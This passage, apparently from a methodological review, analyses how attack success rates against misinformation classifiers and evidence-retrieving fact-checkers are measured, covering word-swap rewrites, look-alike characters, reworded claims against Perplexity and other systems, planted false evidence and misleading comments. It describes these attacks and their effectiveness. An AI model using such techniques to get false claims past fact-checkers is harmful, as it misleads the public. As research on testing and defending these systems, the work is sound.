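The usual remedy is to set a minimum similarity between the original and the rewrite, and to count only successes above it. Przybyła and colleagues object that nobody knows where to put the limit, for instance how many words can change in a news article before it becomes more or less credible. They instead give each rewrite a score:

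- BODEGA score = confusion score × semantic score × character score

The confusion score is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 if it didn't, so its average over all items is the success rate. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge how close two sentences are in meaning, and runs from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. The character score measures how much of the spelling is unchanged:

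- character score = 1 − (number of character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

Here the number of edits is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

Despite its 100% success rate on rumours, the attack had a BODEGA score of only 0.44 (1.00 × 0.46 × 0.96), because the average semantic score was 0.46 and the average character score was 0.96. The attack changed few characters but, by BLEURT's estimate, lost much of the meaning. This estimate is not very reliable because Twitter threads are far from regular language, and Przybyła and colleagues advise caution with the semantic scores for this task.

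The semantic and character scores are averages over successful rewrites only. In the untargeted scenario, the same attack had a success rate of 52%, a semantic score of 0.43 and a character score of 0.95, which multiply to 0.21. The failed attempts already lower the result through the 52%, so including them in the other two averages as zeros would penalise them twice. (BODEGA multiplies the scores for each item before averaging, so multiplying the three averages can give a slightly different result.)

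Averaging only over successes can also make a weak attack look better than it is. DeepWordBug, which alters letters, had a semantic score of 0.70 in the same untargeted test, compared with 0.43 for BERT-ATTACK, but it succeeded on only 12% of the threads. Those were probably the easiest threads, where a tiny edit was enough.

The most extreme case is SCPN, which paraphrases the whole text. On hyperpartisan news, it changed the classifiers' decisions 82% of the time, the second-highest rate of the eight attacks, but its BODEGA score was 0.00, the lowest. Its average character score was 0.02, so almost nothing of the original articles remained. In the targeted scenario, an attacker might do equally well by replacing every article with unrelated text.

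The BODEGA score is more useful for comparing attacks than for judging whether a classifier is safe. A score of 0.44 could mean that every attack succeeded with poor rewrites, or that half succeeded with very good ones. The character score may also be misleading about harm. If an attacker gets a false claim past the classifier by restating it in different words, the defender has failed, but the low character score makes the attack look weak. A defender therefore needs to see the three factors separately, and the success rate is the most important.

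### The 27% figure

Przybyła and colleagues found that the larger language models were often easier to attack than BERT. In their summary, they write that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful. That figure is the relative difference in BODEGA scores in the targeted fact-checking test, where the best attack, BERT-ATTACK, scored 0.52 against GEMMA7B and 0.41 against BERT. The attack's success rate was 80% against GEMMA7B and 62% against BERT.

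The "up to" figure describes the largest gap. In the targeted scenario, GEMMA7B was slightly more vulnerable than BERT on propaganda (the best attack scored 0.53 against GEMMA7B and 0.50 against BERT) and rumours (0.44 and 0.39). These differences could be chance, since each of these tests had at most 136 items. GEMMA7B was much more robust on hyperpartisan news, where the best attack scored 0.31 against it and 0.57 against BERT.

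The comparison also depends on the attack. DeepWordBug succeeded on 27% of the refuted claims that BERT had caught, but only 3% of those that GEMMA7B had caught. Comparing the best attack on each model is reasonable if the attacker can choose the attack, but a platform mainly worried about misspellings would prefer GEMMA7B.

The models differed in training as well as size. To save computing power, the researchers adjusted only a small number of the Gemma models' parameters, whereas they trained BERT in the ordinary way. They don't settle what caused the difference in robustness. The results are good evidence that a larger and more accurate classifier isn't necessarily more robust, but they only weakly support the claim that size itself makes a classifier easier to fool.

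### Rewrites that change the claim

Przybyła and colleagues checked whether a high BODEGA score means a good rewrite by reading the 20 highest-scoring rewrites in each of the four tasks from BERT-ATTACK's untargeted run against the BiLSTM. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of these were rumours and five were fact-checking items. Because the sample included only the highest-scoring rewrites, such changes were probably more common among all successful rewrites.

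The claim in one fact-checking item was that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986, and the evidence supported it. The attack changed the year in the claim to 1987. If the classifier's answer then changed from "supported" to "refuted", both answers were correct. The edit changed one of the claim's 48 characters, giving a character score of 0.98, and the unchanged share is even larger when the evidence is included. A measure of spelling can't distinguish this edit from a harmless typo, and BLEURT evidently didn't penalise it enough.

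A small edit is less likely to change the meaning of a long article. In a hyperpartisan report on the Syrian war, an attack changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo", which made one sentence wrong but left the article's message and slant the same. Thirteen of the 20 rewrites in this task had local changes like this. Whether an edit preserves the meaning therefore depends on the task as well as the edit.

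Researchers had found the same problem in 2020 with classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* tested TextFooler and a genetic algorithm, two word-swapping attacks that BODEGA later included. The researchers asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the edits preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of at least 4 ("agree") as the standard. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70. With stricter checks on meaning and grammar, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

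*Elephant in the Room* (2020) similarly found that most attacks fooled the classifiers, but the altered text was often unnatural and didn't properly preserve the original label.

TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than the genetic algorithm's, but when the 2020 study applied the same stricter constraints to both search methods, the genetic algorithm's search succeeded more often. TextFooler's lead had therefore come from looser rules. BODEGA ran both attacks with their default settings, so its success rates for them may include many edits that a stricter check would reject.

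### What human readers made of the rewrites

In 2024, six teams competed to attack misinformation classifiers in a shared task at the CheckThat! evaluation lab. The organisers, Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), describe the results in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*. They added a fifth task, on tweets about COVID-19, to BODEGA's four. The teams attacked the BiLSTM, BERT and a third classifier, which was revealed a week before the deadline. The third classifier was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, which the organisers had trained on BERT-ATTACK's successful rewrites to make it more robust.

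Team OpenFact won with an average BODEGA score of 0.75 over all tasks and classifiers, followed by TextTrojaners with 0.71. BERT-ATTACK, which the organisers ran for comparison, scored 0.43.

The organisers then had people check 100 successful rewrites from each team. All of these came from the fact-checking task with RoBERTa as the classifier, so the human verdicts can be compared with the automatic scores for the same test. The last column of the table below is the success rate multiplied by the share of rewrites that kept their meaning.

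| Team | Success rate | Semantic score | BODEGA score | Meaning kept, according to people | Success with meaning kept (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |

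The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores were the worst at preserving meaning. TextTrojaners' rewrites had an average BLEURT semantic score of 0.84, but human annotators judged that only 7% of them kept the original meaning. Agreement between annotators was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and half of the annotators came from the competing teams. These limitations are unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 7% and 99%.

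SINAI's attack replaced letters with look-alike characters, so the words still read the same. Its success rate was the lowest, but nearly all its successes were valid. The organisers acknowledge that oddly shaped letters might make readers distrust a post, an effect that neither the BODEGA score nor the human check measures directly.

A low figure in the last column doesn't show that the classifier is robust. An edit may turn one false claim into another, and a classifier that accepts the new claim has still failed. The attacks also generally stopped searching once the classifier's answer changed. If they had rejected edits that changed the meaning and kept searching, they might have found valid ones. The 2020 study of review classifiers checked each edit during the search, which gives a better estimate than discarding bad rewrites afterwards.

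Results for the third classifier, the specially trained RoBERTa, also show how much ASR depends on the attack. On propaganda, BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 70% of items against ordinary BERT but only 32% against this RoBERTa, while OpenFact succeeded on 93% and TextTrojaners on 97%. Part of the improvement against BERT-ATTACK may come from RoBERTa being a different model, but the special training clearly didn't make it robust to attacks in general. Some of OpenFact's and TextTrojaners' successes may be invalid, since nobody checked the propaganda rewrites by hand.

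OpenFact's experiments show how easily an attacker can raise its success rate by preserving less of the meaning. Lewoniewski and colleagues relaxed BERT-ATTACK's similarity requirement for replacement words and let it consider more of them. Its success rate against BERT on propaganda rose from 69% to 80%, while the semantic score fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, so the BODEGA score also rose. That small drop is weak evidence that the edits kept the meaning, given how badly BLEURT misjudged the fact-checking rewrites.

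### A higher success rate with a lower score

In June 2025, members of TextTrojaners published a fuller account of their attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025). The attack develops several partly edited versions of a text at once and keeps the most promising. The paper's summary reports a success rate of over 99%, but its counts across the five tasks and three classifiers give 97% (6,503 successful rewrites out of 6,693 attacks). The rate was only 80% for rumours against BERT.

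BeamAttack had the highest success rate in most tests, but often did not have the highest BODEGA score. On hyperpartisan news with RoBERTa as the classifier, BeamAttack succeeded on 100% of articles and OpenFact on 99%. But BeamAttack had a lower semantic score (0.72 vs. 0.86) and a lower BODEGA score (0.67 vs. 0.83). In eight of the 15 combinations of task and classifier, BeamAttack had a higher success rate than OpenFact but a lower BODEGA score.

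The BODEGA score is probably the better guide to which attack is more dangerous on long news articles, where BLEURT has many unchanged sentences to compare. On fact checking, the score is not very informative about either attack, because people rejected around 90% of both teams' rewrites.

Fazla and colleagues found that, of the TextTrojaners rewrites that people checked, 63% had changed the meaning and 30% were nonsense. In one, the claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants". The attack chooses words that fit the sentence's grammar and have the greatest effect on the classifier, but they don't have to mean the same as the originals. It inserted the word "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488. These edits reveal that the classifiers overreact to certain words, but they are of little use to an attacker who wants to spread a particular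 rumour.

Newer language models can propose edits that take the meaning into account. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, tested this on BODEGA's four tasks and four classifiers, with at most 50 queries per item. One version of their attack used a language model's rewrites whole, while the other split them into small changes and applied these gradually.

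Against BERT on the propaganda task, whole rewrites succeeded 56% of the time and gradual ones 39%, but gradual rewrites had the higher BODEGA score (0.23 versus 0.16). On fact checking, whole rewrites had both a higher success rate (64% versus 44%) and a higher BODEGA score (0.38 versus 0.33). The Gemma classifiers were again not necessarily more robust than BERT.

Two linguists compared rewrites from the new attack with those from the strongest older attack in each test. When they had a preference, they judged the new attack's rewrite closer to the original meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. But the preferred rewrite may still change the claim, so the comparison doesn't show what share of successful attacks kept the meaning. The new attack's success rates therefore can't be corrected as the shared task's can.

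## Fact-checking systems that look up evidence

A fact-checking system that searches for evidence can fail in more ways than a classifier that uses only the claim's text. A reworded claim may cause the system to retrieve the wrong documents or misinterpret the right ones. An attacker can also leave the claim unchanged and plant false documents for the system to find. Published attack success rates (ASRs) range from about 20% to over 90% for both reworded claims and planted evidence, but the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

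### Four systems and their reworded claims

*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) tested four systems on claims that a language model had reworded. The attacker sees only whether the system's answer is right or wrong and gets ten tries per claim. After a failed try, a second language model uses the earlier results to revise the first one's instructions.

Perplexity is a commercial AI search service, and the researchers used Sonar, its fastest and cheapest model. Verifact and a system that uses in-context learning (putting worked examples in a language model's prompt) are academic designs that search Google. ClaimBuster is one of the oldest automated fact-checkers.

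The test used 500 political statements from LIAR-New, a dataset of statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact has rated. Bethany and colleagues merged PolitiFact's six ratings into two, counting "half-true" and anything better as true.

| System | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy under attack (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.20% | 19.95% | 69.0% |
| Verifact | 82.40% | 40.34% | 49.2% |
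| In-context learning | 71.20% | 30.35% | 49.6% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.00% | 97.02% | 1.8% |

The ASR is calculated only on claims, both true and false, that the system judged correctly before the attack. Accuracy under attack is therefore clean accuracy × (1 − ASR), as in the TextAttack example.

Verifact's clean accuracy was 11 points higher than the in-context learning system's, but it lost 40% of its correct answers under attack, while the in-context learning system lost 30%. Their accuracy under attack differed by only 0.4 points, or about two claims out of 500. A reader who saw only the ASRs would have thought the in-context learning system clearly safer, and one who saw only clean accuracy would have picked Verifact. Perplexity was best and ClaimBuster worst on clean accuracy, ASR and accuracy under attack.

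The average ASR of 46.92% that Bethany and colleagues give in their summary owes a lot to ClaimBuster. Without it, the average is 30%.

The choice of attack mattered even more than the choice of system. TextFooler, a word-swapping attack in BODEGA, succeeded on only 1.16% of claims against Perplexity. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had to develop the older attacks against a stand-in model. But a company that tested Perplexity only this way would have concluded that it was almost immune.

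### Answering "false" every time

LIAR-New contains 1,663 false and 294 true claims, so a program that always answers "false" would be right 85% of the time. That is a fair baseline for the 500 test claims only if they have a similar mix. Bethany and colleagues don't report the mix, and they left out claims too vague to verify, which could have changed it. However, a sample of 422 false and 78 true claims reproduces all their accuracy, precision, recall and F1 scores to two decimal places, so this was almost certainly the mix.

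On that sample, always answering "false" gives 84.4% accuracy. Only Perplexity did better, classifying nine more claims correctly. Verifact scored below this baseline, at 82.40%.

The program is the same as detector C and has an ASR of 0%, so its accuracy under attack is also 84.4%, 15 points higher than Perplexity's. When one class is this common, a useless detector can score well on accuracy under attack, just as it can on ASR.

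Bethany and colleagues also report three scores that treat the two classes equally. Recall is false accuracy for the false claims and factual accuracy for the true ones. Precision is the share of a label's uses that are correct. F1 combines the two:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A "macro" score is the unweighted average of the scores for each class, however many claims each class contains. With two classes, macro recall equals balanced accuracy. The counts below follow from the published scores.

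| System | False claims judged correctly (of 422) | True claims judged correctly (of 78) | Balanced accuracy | Macro precision | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 402 | 29 | 66.2% | 74.2% | 68.9% |
| Verifact | 382 | 30 | 64.5% | 65.9% | 65.1% |
| In-context learning | 328 | 28 | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Always "false" | 422 | 0 | 50.0% | 42.2% | 45.8% |

(The program never answers "true", so its precision on that class is undefined and counts here as zero.)

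Perplexity was 86% accurate overall but only 37% accurate on true claims, calling 49 of the 78 false. Half of the "true" claims in LIAR-New are rated only half-true, and calling one of those false is a smaller mistake than calling a fully true claim false. Even so, a tool that put warnings on nearly two-thirds of the claims in this group would annoy a lot of people.

Of the 431 claims that Perplexity first judged correctly, 402 were false, so its ASR mostly reflects false claims that escaped detection. About 86 attacks succeeded, at most 29 of them on true claims. The ASR on the false claims it first caught is therefore between 14% (57 of 402) and 21% (86 of 402).

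### ClaimBuster's 97%

ClaimBuster is missing from the second table because it has a third answer, "not enough information". Bethany and colleagues count this answer as wrong, reasoning that the claims should be verifiable.

Its published scores match only if the macro averages include that third label, which is never the right answer in this dataset. If so, ClaimBuster judged 259 false claims and 46 true ones correctly, gave one wrong verdict by labeling a false claim true, and answered "not enough information" to the other 194.

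By these counts, ClaimBuster recognised 59% of the true claims, more than any of the other three systems. Bethany and colleagues interpret its macro recall of 40.12% as a sign that it misses many true claims, but the figure is low because the average includes a zero for the third label. Averaged over the two real classes, ClaimBuster's macro F1 would be about 75%, the highest of the four.

The ASR of 97.02% has the same problem. The researchers note that ClaimBuster often returned "not enough information" for the reworded claims, so many of the successful attacks probably didn't make it rate a false claim as true. How serious this is depends, as with FEVER's three labels, on whether the platform also holds back claims it can't verify. An ASR that counted only false claims rated true could be far lower.

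### Did the reworded claims mean the same?

Bethany and colleagues accepted a rewrite only if it passed four checks. Two measured its similarity to the original numerically, and in the other two a language model judged whether the core meaning was unchanged and whether the text read well. They ran the checks during the search, so the attack could generate another rewrite if one failed.

To set the similarity thresholds, the researchers had three graduate students rate 200 pairs of original and reworded claims. With the chosen thresholds, the checks let through no rewrite that the students had rejected, but this result is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same pairs. The students' agreement about meaning was 0.61 out of a possible 1.

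The successful rewrites used "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals did, which can change whether a claim is true. If a senator never voted for a tax, "she voted for the tax" is false, but "she reportedly voted for the tax" may be true if a newspaper wrongly reported that she did. A fact-checking system that gives a less confident verdict on the second version hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

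In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such changes can inflate an ASR. They had two language models rewrite 400 false claims from FEVER in five styles, and counted a success only if the original false statement could still be recovered from the rewrite. One claim gave the release year of the film *Reign Over Me* as 2010 instead of 2007. A rewrite gave the correct year and added that some insiders believed the film was filmed in 2005. The classifier stopped refuting the claim, so the rewrite counts as a success under the ordinary ASR, even though it no longer makes the original false claim.

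In the most extreme result, the ASR fell from 78.40% to 0.27%, because only one of the 294 successful attacks on 375 claims kept the false statement. A large fall was to be expected, since the rewriting style in that test deliberately removes or weakens details. The automatic check is also imperfect and agreed with human judges on 87.5% of a sample of 400 pairs.

The ASRs that Bethany and colleagues report are probably inflated much less, because their checks should reject most rewrites that drop or replace a fact. Hedged wording is harder to rule out. For example, Cen and colleagues accept a rewrite in which "insider reports have indicated" that the film dates from 2010.

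### One to five planted passages

*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added false passages to the database that the system searches and left the claims unchanged. For the false claim that KFC has no store in Kentucky, one passage cited an invented state regulation closing all KFC stores there. The study tested 11 language models as fact-checkers on four datasets, with 100 claims from each.

They count an attack as successful only if the verdict flips from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse. They count a change to "not enough information" as a failure, whereas Bethany and colleagues would count it as a success. In one test on FEVER with five planted passages, the ASR was 81% under the stricter rule and 91% when changes to "not enough information" also counted.

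For each dataset, Wu and colleagues chose 50 claims that the system had supported and 50 that it had refuted, apparently regardless of whether those verdicts were correct. If the system had wrongly supported a false claim and the attack made it refute the claim, the attack would count as a success even though the new verdict is correct. The ASR therefore measures how easily an attacker can reverse a verdict. It can't be combined with clean accuracy to calculate accuracy under attack, because the formula works only if every attacked claim started with a correct verdict.

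The table gives the ASR against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, when the system retrieved ten passages per claim.

| Planted passages per claim | FEVER (general) | HealthVer (health) | SciFact (science) | Climate-FEVER (climate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 21% | 48% | 40% |
| 2 | 53% | 40% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 59% | 54% | 72% | 57% |
| 4 | 57% | 57% | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 63% | 59% | 82% | 67% |

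On average, one passage among ten reversed 38% of verdicts, and five passages reversed 68%. The second passage raised the average by about 15 percentage points, and the fifth by about four. Small drops, such as the one from 59% to 57% on FEVER, are a difference of only two claims and are probably noise.

In their summary, Wu and colleagues give a higher average ASR, 86%. It appears to come from tests in which they planted five passages and the system also retrieved five. Nearly all the planted passages reached the top five, so the system had almost no genuine evidence. When it retrieved ten passages, about half of them genuine, the averages were between 65% and 80%, depending on the type of model. These lower figures are more relevant to the researchers' question of whether an attack works when genuine evidence is also present.

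They also describe the planted evidence as less than one passage in a million. This is correct for FEVER, where five passages join a database of 5.4 million, but it makes the attack sound subtler than it is. SciFact's database has only 5,183 passages, so the same five make up about one in a thousand. That share is a thousand times higher than for FEVER, but the ASR is only 19 points higher, and HealthVer, with a similarly small database, has a lower ASR than FEVER. The system reads only the few passages at the top of its search results, and these attacks are designed to put the false ones there. Reporting the number of planted passages beside the number retrieved would be more informative than reporting their share of the database.

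The ASR also varied with how well known the facts were. On FEVER, it was 52% when the model's own knowledge, the retrieved evidence and the correct answer all agreed, and 75% when the model's knowledge conflicted with the evidence. The same system would look much less robust on a test set full of obscure claims.

### Systems that break a claim into questions

Some newer fact-checkers split a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each one. The searches may then miss a false passage about the whole claim, or the passage may affect only one of the answers. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that plants evidence for the smaller questions as well. The attack also uses the explanation published with the system's original verdict, which reveals the evidence that mattered most.

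They attacked only claims that the system had correctly judged supported or refuted, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. As in the previous study, the ASR counts only complete reversals, from supported to refuted or from refuted to supported. But He and colleagues also report how often the system gave any wrong verdict, including "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence".

| Planted evidence | Items per claim (approx.) | DEFAME: ASR | DEFAME: any wrong verdict | InFact: ASR | InFact: any wrong verdict |
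|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 42.4% | 55.8% | 46.0% | 65.3% |
| 2% | 16 | 52.0% | 66.5% | 54.5% | 74.5% |
| 4% | 33 | 58.4% | 69.9% | 56.6% | 77.7% |
| 8% | 66 | 63.6% | 74.7% | 59.9% | 77.0% |

The percentages in the first column are relative to the genuine evidence. Each claim has its own collection, which averages 823 genuine items, so 1% here means about eight items. That is not many more than the five that Wu and colleagues planted among 5.4 million. The two studies' planting rates differ by a factor of about ten thousand, although their attackers do similar amounts of work.

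Planting eight times as much evidence raised the new attack's ASR by 21 points on DEFAME and 14 on InFact. Weaker attacks gained even less. On DEFAME, the ASR of PoisonedRAG, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, rose from 33.5% with eight planted items to 45.0% with 33, then fell to 42.4% with 66. With 16 items, it was still slightly below the new attack's ASR with eight.

He and colleagues report "8.9%–21.2% higher attack success rates" than PoisonedRAG. These are percentage-point differences, and both come from tests on DEFAME. With 1% planted, the new attack succeeded 42.4% of the time, compared with 33.5% for PoisonedRAG. With 8% planted, the rates were 63.6% and 42.4%. The relative increases are 27% and 50%. On a simple system that doesn't split claims, the new attack was only one point ahead of PoisonedRAG with 1% planted.

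Attackers can use the published explanations to decide which questions to concentrate on. With 1% planted, this raised the ASR on InFact from 33.6% to 46.0%. With 8% planted, it added only three points, presumably because the attacker then had enough documents to cover every question. Hiding the explanations would therefore protect mainly against attackers with few documents, and readers would lose the reasons for each verdict.

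The column for any wrong verdict matters when evaluating defences. One defence groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes groups whose passages are suspiciously alike. Against PoisonedRAG on DEFAME, with 1% planted, it cut the ASR from 33.5% to 10.0%, but the rate of any wrong verdict fell only from 47.6% to 35.3%. Many of the prevented reversals evidently became non-committal answers. That is an improvement, since the system no longer presents the falsehood as true, but a much smaller one than the drop in ASR suggests.

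Some of the wrong verdicts may also be unrelated to the attack. The researchers ran the language models at a setting that lets answers vary from one run to the next, and selected claims the system had judged correctly once. It would probably have got a few of these wrong on a second run anyway. A repeat run without planted evidence would show how many, but their main table doesn't include one.

### What each rate leaves untested

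An altered claim causes an error only in its new wording, so other users who submit the original should still get a correct verdict. Planted evidence affects everyone who asks about the claim, in almost any wording, for as long as the system keeps retrieving it.

Rewording a claim before checking it can undo an attack on its wording, but it doesn't remove false documents planted as evidence. Bethany and colleagues had a language model simplify the successful rewrites before the system checked them, which lowered the ASR from 40.34% to 20.77% for Verifact and from 19.95% to 10.43% for Perplexity. An attacker who could test rewrites against the simplifier would probably do better. He and colleagues tested paraphrasing the claim as a defence against planted evidence. With 1% planted evidence, the ASR on DEFAME fell only from 42.4% to 39.4%.

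Planting evidence also takes more access than submitting a reworded claim, which is why *DECEIVE-AFC* excludes it. He and colleagues consider it realistic because the evidence in their test set comes from nearly 400,000 sources, including sites where users can post. Both views have merit, since posting a false document is easy but getting a search engine to rank it highly is harder. He and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, put the documents straight into the database, so their ASRs measure success only after the planting has worked. If only one in ten planting attempts worked, an ASR of 42% would mean about four successes per 100 attempts.

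The two weaknesses can overlap, because rewording a claim can change what the search retrieves. For this reason, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, classes some reworded claims as threats to the evidence. Cen and colleagues avoid the overlap by giving the classifier the same evidence before and after the rewrite, so their ASR measures only failures in comparing the claim with the evidence. The ASRs for Perplexity and Verifact combine both kinds of failure, so a developer can't tell from Verifact's 40% whether it came from poor searches or from misreading good results.

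False evidence can also harm a classifier during training. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, planted false passages only in the training evidence, then tested the classifier with clean evidence. They measured the damage as a loss of F1 instead of an ASR. The largest relative loss was 46.9%, as F1 fell from 0.28 to 0.15 on a six-label task where the classifier was already poor. On a three-label task, the loss never exceeded 15.2%. These figures come from single runs, so their exact sizes are uncertain. An ASR that compares verdicts before and after an attack on a finished system would miss this damage, because the "before" verdicts would already be worse.

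## Attacks in both directions: false passed as true, true flagged as false

An attacker may want a misinformation classifier to pass a false story or to flag a true one. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) suggests that someone could hire attackers to promote fake news or to discredit real news so that a platform removes it. Averaged across five detectors, its attack succeeded 94% of the time when the goal was a "real" label and 93.5% of the time when the goal was a "fake" one. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) similarly distinguishes integrity violations, which let malicious content through, from availability violations, which also block legitimate content.

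Many later papers combine the two harms in one attack success rate (ASR). Three rates are possible, using these papers' words "fake" and "real" for false and true items:

- fake-to-real rate = the ASR over items first caught, which BODEGA's targeted scenario also measures
- real-to-fake rate = real items left unflagged before the attack but flagged under it ÷ real items left unflagged before the attack
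- pooled rate = all correct answers that the attack made wrong ÷ all answers that were correct before it

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Koren, Underwood and colleagues call the two harms "fake news promotion" and "real news demotion". They found that adding readers' comments on a similar topic was particularly effective for promoting fake news, so an attack can be stronger in one direction than the other.

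### How the mix of items changes the pooled rate

Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 real items and 1,000 fake ones. Before an attack, it correctly classifies 900 of the real items and 800 of the fake ones. The attack flips 90 of those 900 and 400 of those 800. The test set then gains 8,000 more real items, on which the detector does exactly as well as on the first 1,000.

| Test set | Real-to-fake | Fake-to-real | Pooled |
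|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, 1,000 fake | 90 of 900 (10%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 490 of 1,700 (28.8%) |
| 9,000 real, 1,000 fake | 810 of 8,100 (10%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 1,210 of 8,900 (13.6%) |

The pooled rate falls by more than half, although the detector and the attack are the same. It is a weighted average:

- pooled rate = w × real-to-fake rate + (1 − w) × fake-to-real rate

Here w is the share of real items among those the detector initially classified correctly. In the example, w rises from 53% to 91%, which moves the pooled rate towards 10%.

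A worse detector can also have a higher w. If a detector has the same two directional rates but catches only 100 of the 1,000 fake items before the attack, its pooled rate on the balanced test set is 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. This is about half the better detector's rate, so the worse detector looks more robust because it catches so little fake news.

False accuracy and factual accuracy under attack don't depend on the mix of false and factual items in the test set. If the attack corrects none of the original mistakes, the first detector's false accuracy falls from 80% to 40% and its factual accuracy falls from 90% to 81% on both test sets. The worse detector's false accuracy falls from 10% to 5%.

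Averaging the two directional rates with equal weights would also remove the effect of the mix. But the average would be 30% whether the detector lost half of its correct flags and a tenth of its correct passes, or the reverse. No set of weights is obviously right, because researchers choose the mix in a test set and the mix in real attacks depends on what attackers want.

### Misleading comments under unchanged news

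Some detectors read the comments under a news item as well as the item itself. In *Group-Adaptive Adversarial Learning for Robust Fake News Detection Against Malicious Comments*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) attacked such detectors by adding misleading comments written by language models. For example, one comment under a true report of no new respiratory cases that week claims that a hospital had reported 47. They also built a more robust detector, called CogniDir in a revised version of the paper.

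The attack leaves the news text unchanged, so the correct label stays the same. This avoids a problem in BODEGA, where rewrites can change the claim. An attack succeeds when it turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, and the main ASR pools both directions. Tong and colleagues also report the directions separately for GenFEND, an earlier detector they use as a representative example. Weibo16 and Weibo20 are Chinese datasets, and RumourEval-19 is English.

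| Dataset | F1 before the attack (mean of three runs) | F1 under attack | Real-to-fake | Fake-to-real | Pooled (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | 0.921 | 0.578 | 36.4% | 47.9% | 41% |
| Weibo20 | 0.889 | 0.640 | 39.0% | 31.6% | 36% |
| RumourEval-19 | 0.662 | 0.456 | 54.5% | 50.0% | 53% |

The estimates in the last column weight the two rates by the number of real and fake items in each test set. This assumes that GenFEND correctly classified the same share of real and fake items before the attack.

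The pooled rates for the two Weibo datasets are about five points apart, but the fake-to-real rates are 16 points apart. The real-to-fake rates differ slightly in the opposite direction. For a platform mainly worried about missed falsehoods, the attack would be much more serious on Weibo16, but the pooled rates barely show this difference. On RumourEval-19, the two directional rates are too close to rank, because the test set has only 16 fake items and one item moves the fake-to-real rate by at least six points.

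Tong and colleagues conclude that the detector has a general weakness, since the attack works well in both directions. That seems right, but they needed a separate rate for each direction to show it, because a pooled rate of 41% could also come from an attack that rarely worked on real items.

F1 doesn't show the direction either, because it is a macro average. It can also rank the damage differently from the directional rates. F1 fell least on RumourEval-19, by about 0.21, although both directional rates were highest there. GenFEND had made more mistakes on that dataset before the attack, so its F1 had less room to fall. F1 also improves if a misleading comment corrects a mistake, which the ASR doesn't count.

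Training on misleading comments raised CogniDir's F1 under attack from 0.789 to 0.943 on Weibo16. Some of this kind of improvement may come from learning the style of the attack comments. When one language model wrote the comments for both training and testing, F1 on RumourEval-19 reached 0.924, higher than the 0.822 without any attack. With comments from three models, it was 0.812. Tong and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned the single model's writing patterns. A detector could also learn to believe the opposite of what the comments claim, if misleading comments usually praise fake stories and cast doubt on real ones. Attack success rates in each direction, measured before and after training, would at least show whether CogniDir had improved on both fake and real news.

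### Positive, negative and neutral rewrites

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (January 2026), Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth tested whether changing an article's emotional tone fools detectors. They instructed a language model to rewrite each article but keep the facts. The main tests used political news from PolitiFact (45 real and 45 fake articles) and celebrity news from GossipCop (792 of each). They used a third dataset, LUN, to check whether their own defence worked on unfamiliar news.

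The researchers thought that real news tends to sound positive and fake news negative, so they made the real articles negative and the fake ones positive. RoBERTa and SheepDog are detectors trained on fake news, and SheepDog's training also included articles rewritten in different styles. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are general language models that the researchers only prompted for a verdict. The figures are macro F1 scores in per cent.

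| Detector | PolitiFact: original | PolitiFact: rewritten | GossipCop: original | GossipCop: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.33 | 59.82 | 74.05 | 57.96 |
| SheepDog | 89.92 | 78.44 | 77.08 | 70.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.66 | 67.74 | 54.38 | 50.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.40 | 53.25 | 46.82 | 41.35 |

Llama's score fell the least under attack on GossipCop and PolitiFact, and Tahmasebi and colleagues call it the most robust. But on both datasets, SheepDog scored higher under attack than Llama did without an attack.

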